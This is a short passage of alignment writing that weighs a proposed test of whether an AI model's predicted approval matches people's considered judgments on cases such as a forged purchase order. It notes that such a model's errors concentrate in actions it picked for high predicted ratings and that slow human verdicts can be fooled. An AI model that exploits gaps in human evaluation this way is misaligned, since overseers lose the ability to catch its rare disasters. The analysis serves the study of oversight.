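If the assistant passed Christiano's test with real people, the company would have good evidence that, on similar cases, its predictions were closer to people's considered views than their hurried verdicts were. The cases would have to include actions that the assistant had chosen for their high predicted ratings, because its errors are concentrated there. Even then, 680 cases would probably include none of its rare disasters. The test also treats the slow verdict as correct. Someone with an afternoon to make phone calls would discover the forged order, but if a fraud also fooled the purchasing department, the test would count a prediction of approval as correct.

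The record may also leave out something the accountant knew. If a supplier's owner had sounded frightened on the phone that morning, the accountant's quick verdict might be right for a reason that neither the assistant nor the people deliberating could see, and the test would count it as a mistake. The company would also have to pay people to deliberate again whenever its rules changed.
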